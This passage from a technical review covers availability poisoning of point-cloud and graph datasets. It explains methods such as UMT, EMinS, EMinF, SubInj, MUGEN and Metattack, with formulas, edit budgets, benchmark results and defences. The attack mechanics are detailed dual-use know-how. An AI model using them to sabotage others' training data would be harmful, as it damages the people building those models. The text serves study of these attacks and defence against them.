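Poisoning by rotation alone hardly affects this network. The largest drop in accuracy is nine points, on ModelNet40, where results varied considerably between the three runs. Adding class-wise scaling makes accuracy collapse on four of the five datasets, because every distance the network uses shrinks along with the object. On ShapeNetPart, accuracy falls below the 6% expected from random guessing among 16 categories.

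3DGCN, by contrast, withstands scaling much better than rotation. When Wang and colleagues poisoned ModelNet40, it scored 88.72% with scaling alone but only 24.59% with rotation alone. RIConv, an older rotation-invariant network, scored 88.25% on the rotated data and 32.25% on the scaled data.

LGR-Net scored only 40.24% on the rotated data, although it is also supposed to be rotation-invariant and Wang and colleagues cite its resistance to rotation. CurveNet, which is not designed to be rotation-invariant, scored not far below it, at 36.87%. A truly invariant network should lose no accuracy when the data is rotated, so some information about orientation must have reached LGR-Net in these tests.

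A trainer can also rescale every object before using an invariant network such as RIConv++. Rescaling would leave only the rotation, so accuracy on ModelNet40 should be close to the 75.86% in the table. This would undo most of the effect of the basic version of UMT without any clean data or knowledge of the poisoner's parameters.

Twist and shear are meant to prevent this, because Wang and colleagues knew of no network invariant to them when they published in 2024. Their results for RIConv++ do not show a benefit, since the version with all four changes is weaker on four of the datasets than the version with only rotation and scaling. The benefit should appear only when the trainer has countered both scaling and rotation, a case their main experiments did not test.

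KITTI is the exception in the table, because RIConv++ stays near 99% accuracy on it whatever the poisoner does. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, but in their other results, rotation lowers the average network's accuracy on KITTI far more than the added scaling does, which suggests that a network that ignores rotation loses little. Vehicles and humans also differ so much in shape that the network may not need a shortcut to tell them apart. An owner of driving scans should not count on UMT if the trainer might use a network that ignores rotation, though a dataset with more similar categories could give a different result.

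Invariance lowers accuracy when orientation or size helps identify an object. RIConv++ scored 84.59% on clean ModelNet40, six points lower than PointNet++. A network that ignored size completely could also confuse a toy car with a real one.

### Finding the shortcut in the features

None of the defences so far requires detecting the poison. In image datasets, a linear classifier can often detect it. Such a classifier cannot fit nearly all of an ordinary image dataset, so if it fits nearly all of a released one, the labels must be predictable from something simpler than the objects. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) builds on this by proposing linear classifiers and small networks as detectors.

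Sandoval-Segura and colleagues remove the classifier's directions from the images by orthogonal projection. The classifier has one weight vector for each class. The trainer constructs a matrix $Q$ whose columns have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the same directions as those vectors. Every image $x$ becomes

$$x'=x-QQ^\top x .$$

For a single direction $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and a two-pixel image $x=(2,1)$, the component of $x$ along $w$ is $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$. Subtracting $2w$ leaves $x'=(0.8,-0.6)$, which has no component along $w$. If the poisoner had added different multiples of $w$ to images of dogs and cats, this subtraction would remove the difference. It also removes the natural part of the image along $w$, but that matters little when there are many other directions. For CIFAR-10, the method removes at most 10 directions out of 3,072.

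Neither Zhu's nor Wang's team tested either method on point clouds, although Zhu's team cites both studies and two of its members also wrote *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. Whether these methods work against FC-EM and UMT therefore remains to be shown.

Applying them directly would not work. A cloud of 1,024 points also consists of 3,072 numbers, but the order of the points is arbitrary. A linear function that gives the same answer for every order must treat all points alike, so it can depend only on the sum of their positions. The classifier could therefore detect that a poisoner had moved each class to a different place, but not that the poisoner had rotated or scaled an object about its centre.

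The trainer would first have to compute features that do not depend on the order of the points. For the basic version of UMT, each object's radius may be enough. If the owner had scaled every clean object to a radius of 1 before poisoning, all the poisoned chairs would have exactly the same radius, such as 0.73, and all the poisoned tables would share a different one. A list of radii would expose the poison and the scale factors. Averages of squared coordinates and of products such as $xy$ would help expose the rotations, although clean tables and lamps already differ in these averages.

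FC-EM's shortcut is harder to remove because it lies in features that a deep network computes. Fitting a linear classifier to PointNet's 1,024 features and projecting out the 40 directions for ModelNet40's classes could remove real information about shape along with the shortcut. A trained network is supposed to produce features that separate the classes whether or not the data contain poison, so even a perfect linear fit would not be evidence of poisoning.

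Features from a network trained on other, clean data would be safer, but they would also contain much of the information that distinguishes a chair from a table. The image method works because the poison is easier to recognize from raw pixels than the objects are. A version for point clouds would need features with the same property, and it is not obvious which features have it for FC-EM.

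## Poisoning collections of graphs

In graph classification, each training example is a whole graph, such as a molecule or a network of actors who appeared in the same films. An attacker can alter the edges or node features of each graph and release it with its true label.

*Unlearnable Graph* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) did this by changing edges. Later that year, the same group added two methods in *GraphCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023). Of GraphCloak's three methods, EMinS changes edges, EMinF changes node features, and SubInj inserts a small subgraph into every graph of a class.

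### Why image poisons fit graphs badly

An image poisoner moves each colour value a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A graph poisoner can compute a similar direction by multiplying the message between nodes $u$ and $v$ by the adjacency entry $\alpha_{uv}$, which gives the loss a gradient for every pair of nodes, including pairs without an edge. But $\alpha_{uv}$ has to be 0 or 1, so the poisoner cannot take the small step for which the gradient is accurate.

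Suppose the loss depends on one missing edge as $0.5-0.4\alpha+0.6\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is 0 without the edge and 1 with it. The gradient at $\alpha=0$ is −0.4, so a linear estimate is that adding the edge will lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.1. The loss is actually lowest at $\alpha=1/3$, and adding the whole edge raises it to 0.7. An attacker can't add a third of a chemical bond to reach that minimum, although a pixel could be changed by a fractional amount.

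The poisoner also has few possible edits. A molecule with 18 atoms has 153 pairs of atoms, so a poisoner who may change one bond has 153 options, and one who must change two has 11,628. By contrast, a poisoner can adjust all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image at once.

Liu, Fan and colleagues point out that software is more likely than a person to inspect graph data. This makes small changes hard to hide, though for a different reason than in point clouds. An anomaly detector or a chemistry program may catch an edit that nobody would notice in a drawing of the graph.

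### Flipping edges by gradient

EMinS stands for error-minimising structural poisoning. As in EM for images, the poisoner alternates between training a surrogate and altering the data to lower the surrogate's loss. With $g_{uv}=\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\alpha_{uv}$, the rule for each selected pair is

$$\alpha'_{uv}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \alpha_{uv}=1 \text{ and } g_{uv}>0,\\ 1 & \text{if } \alpha_{uv}=0 \text{ and } g_{uv}<0,\\ \alpha_{uv} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

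Adding or deleting the edge between $u$ and $v$ changes the loss by about $(1-2\alpha_{uv})\,g_{uv}$. Among the edits for which this estimate is negative, the poisoner makes those with the largest absolute gradients, up to the edit budget $c$.

The search stops early if no flip is expected to lower the loss, which happens when all existing edges have negative gradients and all missing edges have positive gradients. Both papers have "or" instead of "and" in this condition, but the search should continue if even one addition or deletion is expected to lower the loss.

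For example, a graph might have nodes A, B, C and D and edges A–B, B–C and C–D. The gradients in the table are invented.

| Pair | Edge | Gradient | Predicted change in loss if flipped | Useful flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | present | −0.50 | +0.50 | none |
| B–C | present | +0.30 | −0.30 | delete |
| C–D | present | −0.10 | +0.10 | none |
| A–C | missing | −0.40 | −0.40 | add |
| A–D | missing | +0.20 | +0.20 | none |
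| B–D | missing | −0.05 | −0.05 | add |

With a budget of two, the best choice is to add A–C and delete B–C, which leaves the edges A–B, A–C and C–D. With a budget of four, the poisoner would also add B–D and leave the fourth edit unused.

The printed selection formula would do worse, because it ranks pairs by the size of the gradient alone. It would use one of the two edits on A–B, even though that edge already exists and the gradient favours keeping it. The software may skip such pairs, but the papers do not mention this.

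### Changing node features

EMinF, or error-minimising feature poisoning, leaves the edges alone and changes categories such as the type of an atom. A computer stores the category as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the atom's type and 0 for all others. The poisoner treats these numbers as continuous, takes four gradient steps of 0.025, and then draws a new category at random. With $x_i$ for the altered numbers and $T=5$, the probability of category $i$ is

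$$p_i=\frac{\exp(Tx_i)}{\sum_j\exp(Tx_j)}.$$

Suppose there are three atom types and an atom starts as $(1,0,0)$. If the gradient favours only the second type, four steps give $(0.9,0.1,-0.1)$, and the probabilities become 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. The atom will almost certainly keep its type, and when it does change, it becomes the third type instead of the second more than a quarter of the time. The poisoner repeats the procedure for hundreds or thousands of rounds, so useful changes can build up, but each draw adds a good deal of randomness.

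### Inserting a subgraph for each class

SubInj (subgraph injection) needs no surrogate model or gradients. For each class, the poisoner generates one small random graph, joining each pair of nodes with probability 0.6. Then, in every training graph of that class, the poisoner randomly picks as many nodes as the small graph has and replaces their features and the edges between them with those of the small graph.

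SubInj is the graph counterpart of class-wise noise. It avoids the ordering problem that such noise has in point clouds, because a subgraph remains the same pattern however the nodes are numbered. Liu, Fan and colleagues took the idea from backdoor attacks, but SubInj keeps the true labels, and the harm appears on test graphs that lack the subgraph.

### What the edit budget allows

For a graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ edges, the budget is

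$$c=\Big\lfloor\min\Big(\frac{E}{10},\ \beta V^2\Big)\Big\rfloor,\qquad \beta=0.05.$$

The table lists the six datasets with their average sizes, and the last column shows the formula's result for those averages. MUTAG contains molecules, ENZYMES and PROTEINS contain protein structures, the two IMDB datasets contain networks of actors, and COLLAB contains networks of scientific co-authors.

| Dataset | Graphs | Classes | Nodes | Edges | Budget |
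|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 2 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 0 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 6 | 32.6 | 30.8 | 3 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 2 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 3 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 2 | 19.8 | 97.1 | 9 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 3 | 13.0 | 66.0 | 6 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 3 | 74.5 | 2,411.7 | 241 |

The edge count for MUTAG must be too low, since joining 18 atoms into one molecule takes at least 17 bonds. With 17 to 20 bonds, the budget would be one or two edits. The counts for ENZYMES and PROTEINS may also be too low.

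On COLLAB, the formula allows 241 changes in a graph with about 74 nodes. If each node has one categorical feature, EMinF may therefore change the feature of every node in a typical graph. The budget is 5% of the square of the number of nodes, so it is a much looser limit on features than it appears.

SubInj may also exceed the budget that limits the other methods. Liu, Fan and colleagues count inserting $n$ nodes as up to $n(n-1)+2n$ changes, which would allow only two nodes in a typical IMDB-BINARY graph. Yet they recommend five, which could take up to 30 changes. If they used five throughout, SubInj could change more than EMinS or EMinF on every dataset except COLLAB.

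### Results on clean test graphs

Liu, Fan and colleagues trained four common graph networks, GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE, which differ mainly in how they combine the vectors of neighbouring nodes. They poisoned the whole training set and ran each experiment three times. For comparison, they also tested random edge edits and EMaxS, which flips edges to raise the loss, as AP does for images. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the four networks.

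| Dataset | Clean | Random edits | EMaxS | EMinS | EMinF | SubInj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 82.9 | 78.3 | 55.5 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 55.5 |
| ENZYMES | 24.7 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| PROTEINS | 67.7 | 62.1 | 68.9 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 45.4 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 76.0 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 54.3 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 43.5 | 38.2 |
| COLLAB | 79.9 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 53.0 |

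SubInj is the strongest method overall, producing the lowest accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of network and dataset. It is also the fastest. Poisoning COLLAB took about 25 minutes with SubInj, 3 hours with EMinF and 64 hours with EMinS, which must compute a gradient for every pair of nodes.

EMinS hardly improves on random edits. It reduced accuracy more than random edits did in 15 of the 24 combinations, and its average advantage was less than one percentage point. On GIN, it did worse than random edits on five of the six datasets. Choosing edges by gradient therefore seems to help very little at these budgets.

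EMinF had its largest effect on GraphSAGE, whose accuracy on COLLAB fell by 47.76 points, from 77.83% to 30.07%. The other three networks lost 12 to 18 points on the same data. EMinF reduces accuracy on the social datasets but has little effect on MUTAG and PROTEINS. Liu, Fan and colleagues attribute this to the higher density of social graphs, which may make networks rely more on node features. A simpler explanation is the budget, which lets EMinF change nearly half the nodes in a typical IMDB graph but only one or two atoms in a molecule.

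The results on the small datasets are weak evidence. The networks scored only 24.7% on clean ENZYMES data, compared with 16.7% for guessing, so poisoning has little accuracy to remove. On MUTAG, GCN and GAT both scored 34.21% in all three runs with EMaxS. That equals 13 out of 38, which suggests that the networks put all of the roughly 38 test molecules into the same class.

The earlier *Unlearnable Graph* reported a much stronger effect for EMinS. Accuracy on COLLAB fell from 77.33% to 42.47% when the poisoner changed at most 5% of the possible edges. In GraphCloak, EMinS never brought any network's accuracy below 63% on that dataset. Both papers used the same flipping rule, and the earlier one also limited edits by the number of nodes and edges. GraphCloak doesn't discuss the discrepancy, but one possible reason is that its experiments ran only 500 optimisation steps on the larger datasets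 to save computation.

### Budgets that are too small

Some networks did slightly better after training on poisoned graphs. GraphSAGE scored 83.33% on MUTAG with EMinF, compared with 79.82% with clean data. Liu, Fan and colleagues suspect that small edits work as data augmentation, and warn data owners that a budget below some threshold could make their data easier to learn. They have no method for finding the threshold.

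The warning is sensible, but the evidence for a threshold is weak. The difference for GraphSAGE is smaller than the standard deviation of either result, and with a test set of 38 molecules, classifying one more or one fewer correctly changes accuracy by 2.6 points.

### Whether the data remain useful for other tasks

An owner may want to prevent one use of the data and allow others. Liu, Fan and colleagues tested whether poisoning can do this on Tox21, a collection of compounds with the results of 12 toxicity tests. They selected labels that were nearly unrelated and roughly balanced the classes. They then poisoned the graphs for one test and trained networks to predict the results of another.

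SubInj reduced GCN's accuracy on the targeted task from 76.00% to 37.00%, and on the second task from 62.33% to 53.00%. The paper concludes that the data keep their value because accuracy on the second task fell by less than ten points. But guessing gives about 50% on balanced data with two classes, so the network lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The results were better on Odor, a dataset of molecules and their smells, where GCN's accuracy on the second task fell from 72.84% to 63.28%.

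### Passing automated inspection

Liu, Fan and colleagues examined the graphs using summary statistics, anomaly detectors and drawings. EMinF leaves the number of edges unchanged. On PROTEINS, EMinS changed the average number of edges by less than 2% and SubInj raised it by 4.8%. On MUTAG, which has the smallest graphs of the biological datasets, SubInj raised the average by 15%. These averages can hide edits, because additions and deletions cancel out.

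They also ran seven anomaly detectors on IMDB-BINARY. Most scores for the poisoned graphs were lower than those for clean graphs or only slightly higher. The results on MUTAG again look worse for the poisoner. One detector, DOMINANT, gave the clean molecules an average score of 0.98 and the SubInj versions between 1.35 and 2.65.

These detectors look for unusual nodes in one large graph, so the researchers had to join the small graphs and average the scores. An average doesn't show whether a detector can pick out individual poisoned graphs. Looking for unusual nodes is also the wrong test for SubInj, because its subgraph is common within its class. A trainer could instead search each class for a small pattern that occurs in all of its graphs and in no other class.

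In the drawings, most graphs looked much the same before and after poisoning. However, according to the conference poster for *Unlearnable Graph*, the edits are perceptible in sparse graphs such as those in MUTAG.

Molecules often have to pass a stricter check. In *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) modelled the usual preparation of molecular data, where software reads a text description of the molecule, rejects impossible bonds and compares the result with the submitted graph. They tested four backdoor methods that edit graphs, and helped the methods by choosing atoms that could take another bond. Even so, only 5% to 26% of the poisoned molecules passed, depending on the method and dataset.

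Nobody has reported the same test for availability poisons, but they could easily fail it too. EMinS may give a carbon atom a fifth bond, and SubInj inserts a group of randomly connected atoms. EMinF may turn a carbon with four bonds into an oxygen, which normally forms two. A poisoner who knows chemistry can avoid such errors, though. Nguyen and colleagues also built a backdoor from chemically valid fragments, and all of its poisoned molecules passed.

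### Unknown networks and partly clean data

EMinS and EMinF normally use a surrogate with the same architecture as the trainer's model. To test whether the poisons transfer between architectures, Liu, Fan and colleagues made them with GCN and trained GIN on them. On IMDB-MULTI, accuracy fell from 51.25% with clean data to 46.89% with EMinS and 46.22% with EMinF, compared with 48.78% with random edits. On IMDB-BINARY, both poisons did less harm than random edits. Accuracy was 69.50% with EMinS, 69.17% with EMinF and 68.00% with random edits.

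Liu, Fan and colleagues say that their methods transfer well, but that no surrogate was reliably best across methods and datasets. SubInj uses no surrogate, so it avoids having to choose one.

SubInj also remains the most effective method when some training graphs are clean. With 80% of IMDB-BINARY poisoned, GCN's accuracy fell from 78.33% to 63.17%, close to the 61.83% with every graph poisoned. Across the three methods, however, accuracy generally rose sharply once the training set contained some clean graphs. As with FC-EM, the researchers report no result for training on the clean graphs alone.

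### Checking each change before accepting it

Research on unlearnable graphs remained sparse after GraphCloak. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues covers graphs only briefly and describes one method, EMinS. The newest method, from *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026), changes node features so that one released dataset resists learning for several tasks at once, including graph and node classification.

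They first examined why poisons of categorical features are weak. When they followed GraphCloak's sampling procedure on MUTAG, 49.4% of the updates raised the loss that the poisoner was trying to lower. MUGEN therefore uses the gradient only to select candidate changes. For a node of type $a$, the predicted effect on the loss of changing it to type $b$ is $g_b-g_a$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the node's one-hot vector. In each graph, the poisoner selects the change predicted to lower the loss most. It then computes the actual loss after making all of these changes together and after making some of them singly, and keeps the best result only if its loss is lower than before.

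The table compares the two procedures on MUTAG under the same budget. It gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to clean training data.

| Procedure | GAT | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, as in GraphCloak | −16.7 | −13.3 | −6.7 | −18.3 |
| Checked changes | −23.3 | −20.0 | −21.7 | −25.0 |

Checking each change helps on all four networks, most on GIN. With random sampling, the poison for GIN was less than two points stronger than random category changes. The differences are uncertain because standard deviations range from 3 to 10 points.

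MUGEN also gives the poisoner a separate loss, much as FC-EM does for point clouds. For class $c$, let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector and $s_c$ the average distance of the class's examples from it. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the loss averages

$$\frac{s_c+s_{c'}}{\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert_2}$$

over all pairs of different classes. It is low when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. In one comparison on PROTEINS, a poison made with the ordinary classification loss changed GCN's accuracy by +0.9 points and GIN's by −1.8, while the new loss gave −16.1 and −17.0. The new loss was weaker, however, when the task was to classify single nodes within the same proteins.

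Liu, Zhao and Liu also compared their feature changes with gradient-guided edge flips on ENZYMES. With matching surrogates, the edge flips lowered accuracy by 0 to 18 points and the feature changes lowered it by 23 to 43. This supports the impression from GraphCloak that edge flipping is weak, although the team was testing its own method, and budgets for edge flips and feature changes are hard to compare.

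The poisons transfer between architectures better than GraphCloak's. On MUTAG, the networks had class-averaged F1-scores between 0.82 and 0.88 when trained on clean data. The poisons lowered these scores by 0.19 to 0.41 across all combinations of the surrogate and the trainer's network.

### Whether graph poisons degenerate

The theorem about penalised point-cloud poisons does not apply directly to these methods, because their edit budget is a hard limit rather than a penalty. No published experiment tests graph poisons for degeneracy, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

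As in REG-EM, the surrogate and the poisoner minimize the same loss, so the gradients shrink as the surrogate learns. But EMinS has no penalty that pushes an edge back toward its original state, and the poisoner uses only the signs and ranking of the gradients, so even a tiny gradient can cause a full edge flip.

The poisoner can still make fewer flips than its budget allows if the search stops early, as in the four-node example with a budget of four. This seems unlikely to happen often in larger graphs. On MUTAG, the poisoner needs to find only one or two useful flips among about 153 node pairs. The tight budget and inaccurate gradients are more plausible reasons for EMinS's weakness there.

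MUGEN's results suggest the same conclusion. If the poisoner's objective rewarded weak poisons, following it more closely should make the poison weaker. When Liu, Zhao and Liu accepted only changes that lowered the loss, the poison became stronger. But their objective includes a separate loss for class clusters, so the result is not conclusive for EMinS, where the two losses are the same. Comparing the number of edits EMinS makes with its budget would show how often it stops early.

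## Poisoning a single graph with labelled nodes

The citation network Cora-ML is a single graph with 2,810 papers, 7,981 links between them and seven topics. In node classification, the trainer knows the topics of some papers and predicts the rest. The unlabelled papers are the test data, but their words and citations are already in the graph during training, an arrangement called transductive learning.

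A graph poisoner can directly alter the surroundings of test nodes, and one edit affects many nodes at once, whereas an image poisoner alters each training picture separately and cannot reach the test pictures. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, lists both points among the main differences between attacks on graphs and on images. Suppose the poisoner links two papers in a citation graph that have five neighbours each and none in common. After two rounds of message passing, the new link has changed the vectors of at least those two papers and their ten neighbours.

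*Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) gives a small example of the harm. A network averages the features around each of two nodes with different labels and gets 0.45 for one and 0.53 for the other. The poisoner adds one edge and both averages become 0.45, so no classifier that uses only these averages can tell the nodes apart.

Low accuracy after such an attack could come from altered test nodes or from badly trained weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) separated the two effects by changing 25% of Cora-ML's edges. A network trained on the clean graph had 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while a network trained on the poisoned graph had only 52% accuracy on the clean one. Most of the accuracy loss therefore comes from badly trained weights, as in availability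 poisoning of images.

### Differentiating through the surrogate's training

Zügner and Günnemann's method, usually called Metattack, leaves the labels and node features alone and changes at most $\Delta$ edges. With $A$ for the clean adjacency matrix and $A'$ for the poisoned one, the poisoner wants to solve

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{test}}\big(A';W^*(A')\big),\qquad W^*(A')\in\arg\min_W\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(A';W),\qquad \lVert A'-A\rVert_0\le2\Delta .$$

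The last condition counts changed entries, and each edge occupies two of them. Image poisoners replace this ideal objective with something cheaper. Zügner and Günnemann instead propagate gradients back through the whole training, which a very simple surrogate makes feasible:

$$f(A,X;W)=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW),\qquad \hat A=D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2},$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. Each multiplication by $\hat A$ mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours, so the surrogate has two rounds of message passing and a single weight matrix $W$. For Cora-ML, $W$ has about 20,000 entries.

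Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, like the penalty weight that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tuned by differentiating through training, but tunes it to make the model worse. If the surrogate trains by $W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(A;W_t)$, the effect of the graph on the weights builds up step by step:

$$\frac{dW_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{dW_t}{dA}-\eta\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(A;W_t).$$

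After $T$ steps, the meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_A^{\mathrm{meta}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{test}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{test}}}{\partial W_T}\,\frac{dW_T}{dA}.$$

The first term is the effect of an edit on the predictions when the weights stay fixed. The second is the effect the edit has on the predictions by changing the weights that training produces.

A model with one weight $w$ shows why the second term matters. Let the training loss be $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$, where $a$ is a number the poisoner can change, and let training start at $w=0$ with $\eta=0.5$. The weight is $0.5a$ after one step, $0.75a$ after two and $0.875a$ after three, so raising $a$ by 1 raises the weight after three steps by 0.875. If the test loss depends only on $w$, the first term is zero and misses this effect, which appears only in the second term.

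### Choosing the edits

As in GraphCloak, the poisoner ranks possible edits by their estimated effect on the loss, but uses the meta-gradient instead of a gradient with fixed weights, and looks for edits that raise the loss. With $a_{uv}$ for the adjacency entry of nodes $u$ and $v$ and $g_{uv}$ for its meta-gradient, the score is

$$S(u,v)=(1-2a_{uv})\,g_{uv}.$$

The poisoner flips the permitted pair with the highest score, trains a fresh surrogate for 100 steps on the new graph, and repeats until the budget runs out. A budget of 5% of the edges allows 399 flips on Cora-ML, each chosen from 3.9 million pairs of nodes.

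The poisoner does not know the test labels, so they need a substitute for $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{test}}$. Meta-Train uses the loss on the labelled training nodes, on the reasoning that a model that fits its training data badly will also generalise badly. However, an overfitted model has a low training loss and still predicts poorly. In Meta-Self, the poisoner first trains a model on the clean graph, uses it to predict the missing labels, and then raises the loss on the unlabelled nodes, treating those predictions as correct. The surrogate still trains only on the known labels.

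The attacker may not remove a node's last edge and may change the distribution of node degrees only slightly. On Citeseer, another citation network, dropping the degree rule barely changed the damage. Zügner and Günnemann conclude that poisoners should always obey the rule, since it hardly weakens the attack. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, cite the same result as a reason to leave the rule out. They add that the degree distribution is only one arbitrary property of a graph and has no clear relation to the node labels. Passing a check on degrees is little evidence that the edits would pass other checks.

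Neither rule limits who can create an edge. In a citation graph, researchers can choose the references in their own papers but cannot add one to somebody else's, whereas Metattack is allowed to link any two nodes.

### Cheaper approximations

The exact meta-gradient requires second derivatives and the surrogate's weights from every training step. The simplest shortcut is to train the surrogate, treat its final weights as fixed and keep only the first term of the meta-gradient. A better approximation adds up gradients along the way:

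$$\nabla_A^{\mathrm{meta}}\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(A;W_t)+(1-\lambda)\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}(A;W_t)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the loss on the predicted labels. Each gradient treats $W_t$ as fixed, so the poisoner no longer has to store the weights from earlier steps. Zügner and Günnemann call the version with $\lambda=1$ A-Meta-Train and the version with $\lambda=0.5$ A-Meta-Both.

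They tested the attacks on Cora-ML, on Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,757 links) and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with two classes and no node features. The trainer knew 10% of the labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of GCN on the unlabelled nodes after the poisoner had changed 5% of the edges. Each figure is an average over five choices of labelled nodes, with ten training runs for each choice. DICE is a baseline that uses all the true labels to randomly delete edges within classes and add edges between classes.

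| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 71.5 | 93.6 |
| DICE | 82.0 | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| Fixed final weights | 82.8 | 71.7 | 92.2 |
| A-Meta-Train | 78.2 | 68.1 | 88.1 |
| A-Meta-Both | 79.3 | 71.4 | 80.2 |
| Meta-Train | 78.0 | 69.7 | 83.7 |
| Meta-Self | 75.5 | 65.4 | 77.5 |
| Meta-gradient with true test labels | 79.0 | 65.8 | 74.4 |

Metattack has almost no effect when it treats the final weights as fixed, so nearly all of its strength comes from accounting for how training responds to changes in the graph. Replacing Meta-Self's predicted labels with the true test labels strengthens the attack on PolBlogs but not on the citation networks, so prediction errors do not limit Meta-Self on the citation networks.

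The damage depends strongly on the budget. These are the figures for Meta-Self against GCN:

| Edges changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.0 | 70.8 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 75.5 | 65.4 | 77.5 |
| 10% | 65.5 | 61.4 | 73.9 |

Changing 1% of the edges barely reduces accuracy on the citation networks. At 5%, GCN does worse on Citeseer than logistic regression that uses only the words in each paper. A trainer could then do better by discarding all the edges, which in practice limits the harm that edge poisoning can do when the node features are informative.

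The poison also affected DeepWalk, which describes nodes by random walks along the edges and uses no node features. On PolBlogs, the accuracy of a classifier trained on DeepWalk's output fell from 94.7% to 41.0% at the 5% budget, which is worse than guessing. On Citeseer, its accuracy did not fall. Poisoning still did some damage when the poisoner knew only 30% of Cora-ML's nodes. With a 10% budget, it lowered GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 78.8%.

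### Relaxing the edges

Metattack chooses edits one at a time, and early choices may fit badly with later ones. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, optimise all the edits together. They give every pair of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of flipping that pair, and require the numbers to add up to at most the budget $\epsilon$. The poisoner can then take ordinary gradient steps.

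After each step, the poisoner has to bring the numbers back into the permitted range, which is easy, unlike projection under a Chamfer limit. The poisoner subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every number and clips the results to between 0 and 1, choosing $\mu$ so that the total meets the budget. If three pairs have the values 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 and the budget is one edge, $\mu$ is 0.45 and the new values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. At the end, the poisoner draws 20 random sets of flips, using the final numbers as probabilities, and keeps the most harmful set within the budget.

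One version of the attack holds the network's weights fixed. The other, called min-max, alternates between retraining the network and updating the edge flips. On Cora with 5% of the edges changed, the fixed-weight version cut a trained GCN's accuracy from 81.8% to 72.0%, while Meta-Self cut it to 77.3%. But the network was not retrained on the altered graphs, and Metattack is designed to harm training.

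The results are closer when the model is retrained. Accuracy on Cora was 69.2% with the better min-max attack and 70.4% with Meta-Self; on Citeseer, it was 60.4% and 60.3%. Xu and colleagues warn that the retrained weights may be poor for reasons unrelated to the poison, which would exaggerate the damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues later described the alternating scheme as weaker than making a poison against fixed weights and then training on it.

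Mujkanovic and colleagues' own attack, Meta-PGD, combines two ideas from 2019, Xu's relaxed edges and a meta-gradient computed through training, so it can revise earlier choices. They found that it was often stronger than greedy Metattack. A search that starts from the unaltered graph can stall, so they sometimes start from a poison made for another model.

### Larger graphs

All these methods consider every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that a common graphics card could handle about 20,000 nodes. On PubMed, which has 19,717, they used an approximate meta-gradient with 30 training steps, and changing 5% of the edges lowered GCN's accuracy only from 86.2% to 83.6%. A graph with 170,000 nodes has about 14 billion pairs, and storing one four-byte number for each would take 58 gigabytes.

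One remedy is to search a random block of node pairs at a time. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts such a method, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), to graphs that can have several edges between the same nodes. The block size is fixed, so memory use does not grow with the number of pairs in the graph. The poisoner resamples the block for a while, then stops and optimises the last one. The block must contain at least as many edges as the poisoner is allowed to change. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) instead computes gradients on a smaller subgraph.

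### Why the new edges join dissimilar nodes

On Cora-ML, 80.8% of Meta-Self's edits were insertions, and most of those joined papers on different topics:

| Edit | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Insertion | 9.4% | 71.4% |

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, explain the preference with a simplified classifier that lets a node's neighbours vote. If a node has $n_1$ neighbours in its own class and $n_2$ in another, its confidence in the right class is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. The poisoner can add an edge of small weight $\delta$ to a node in the other class, or weaken an existing edge within the class by $\delta$:

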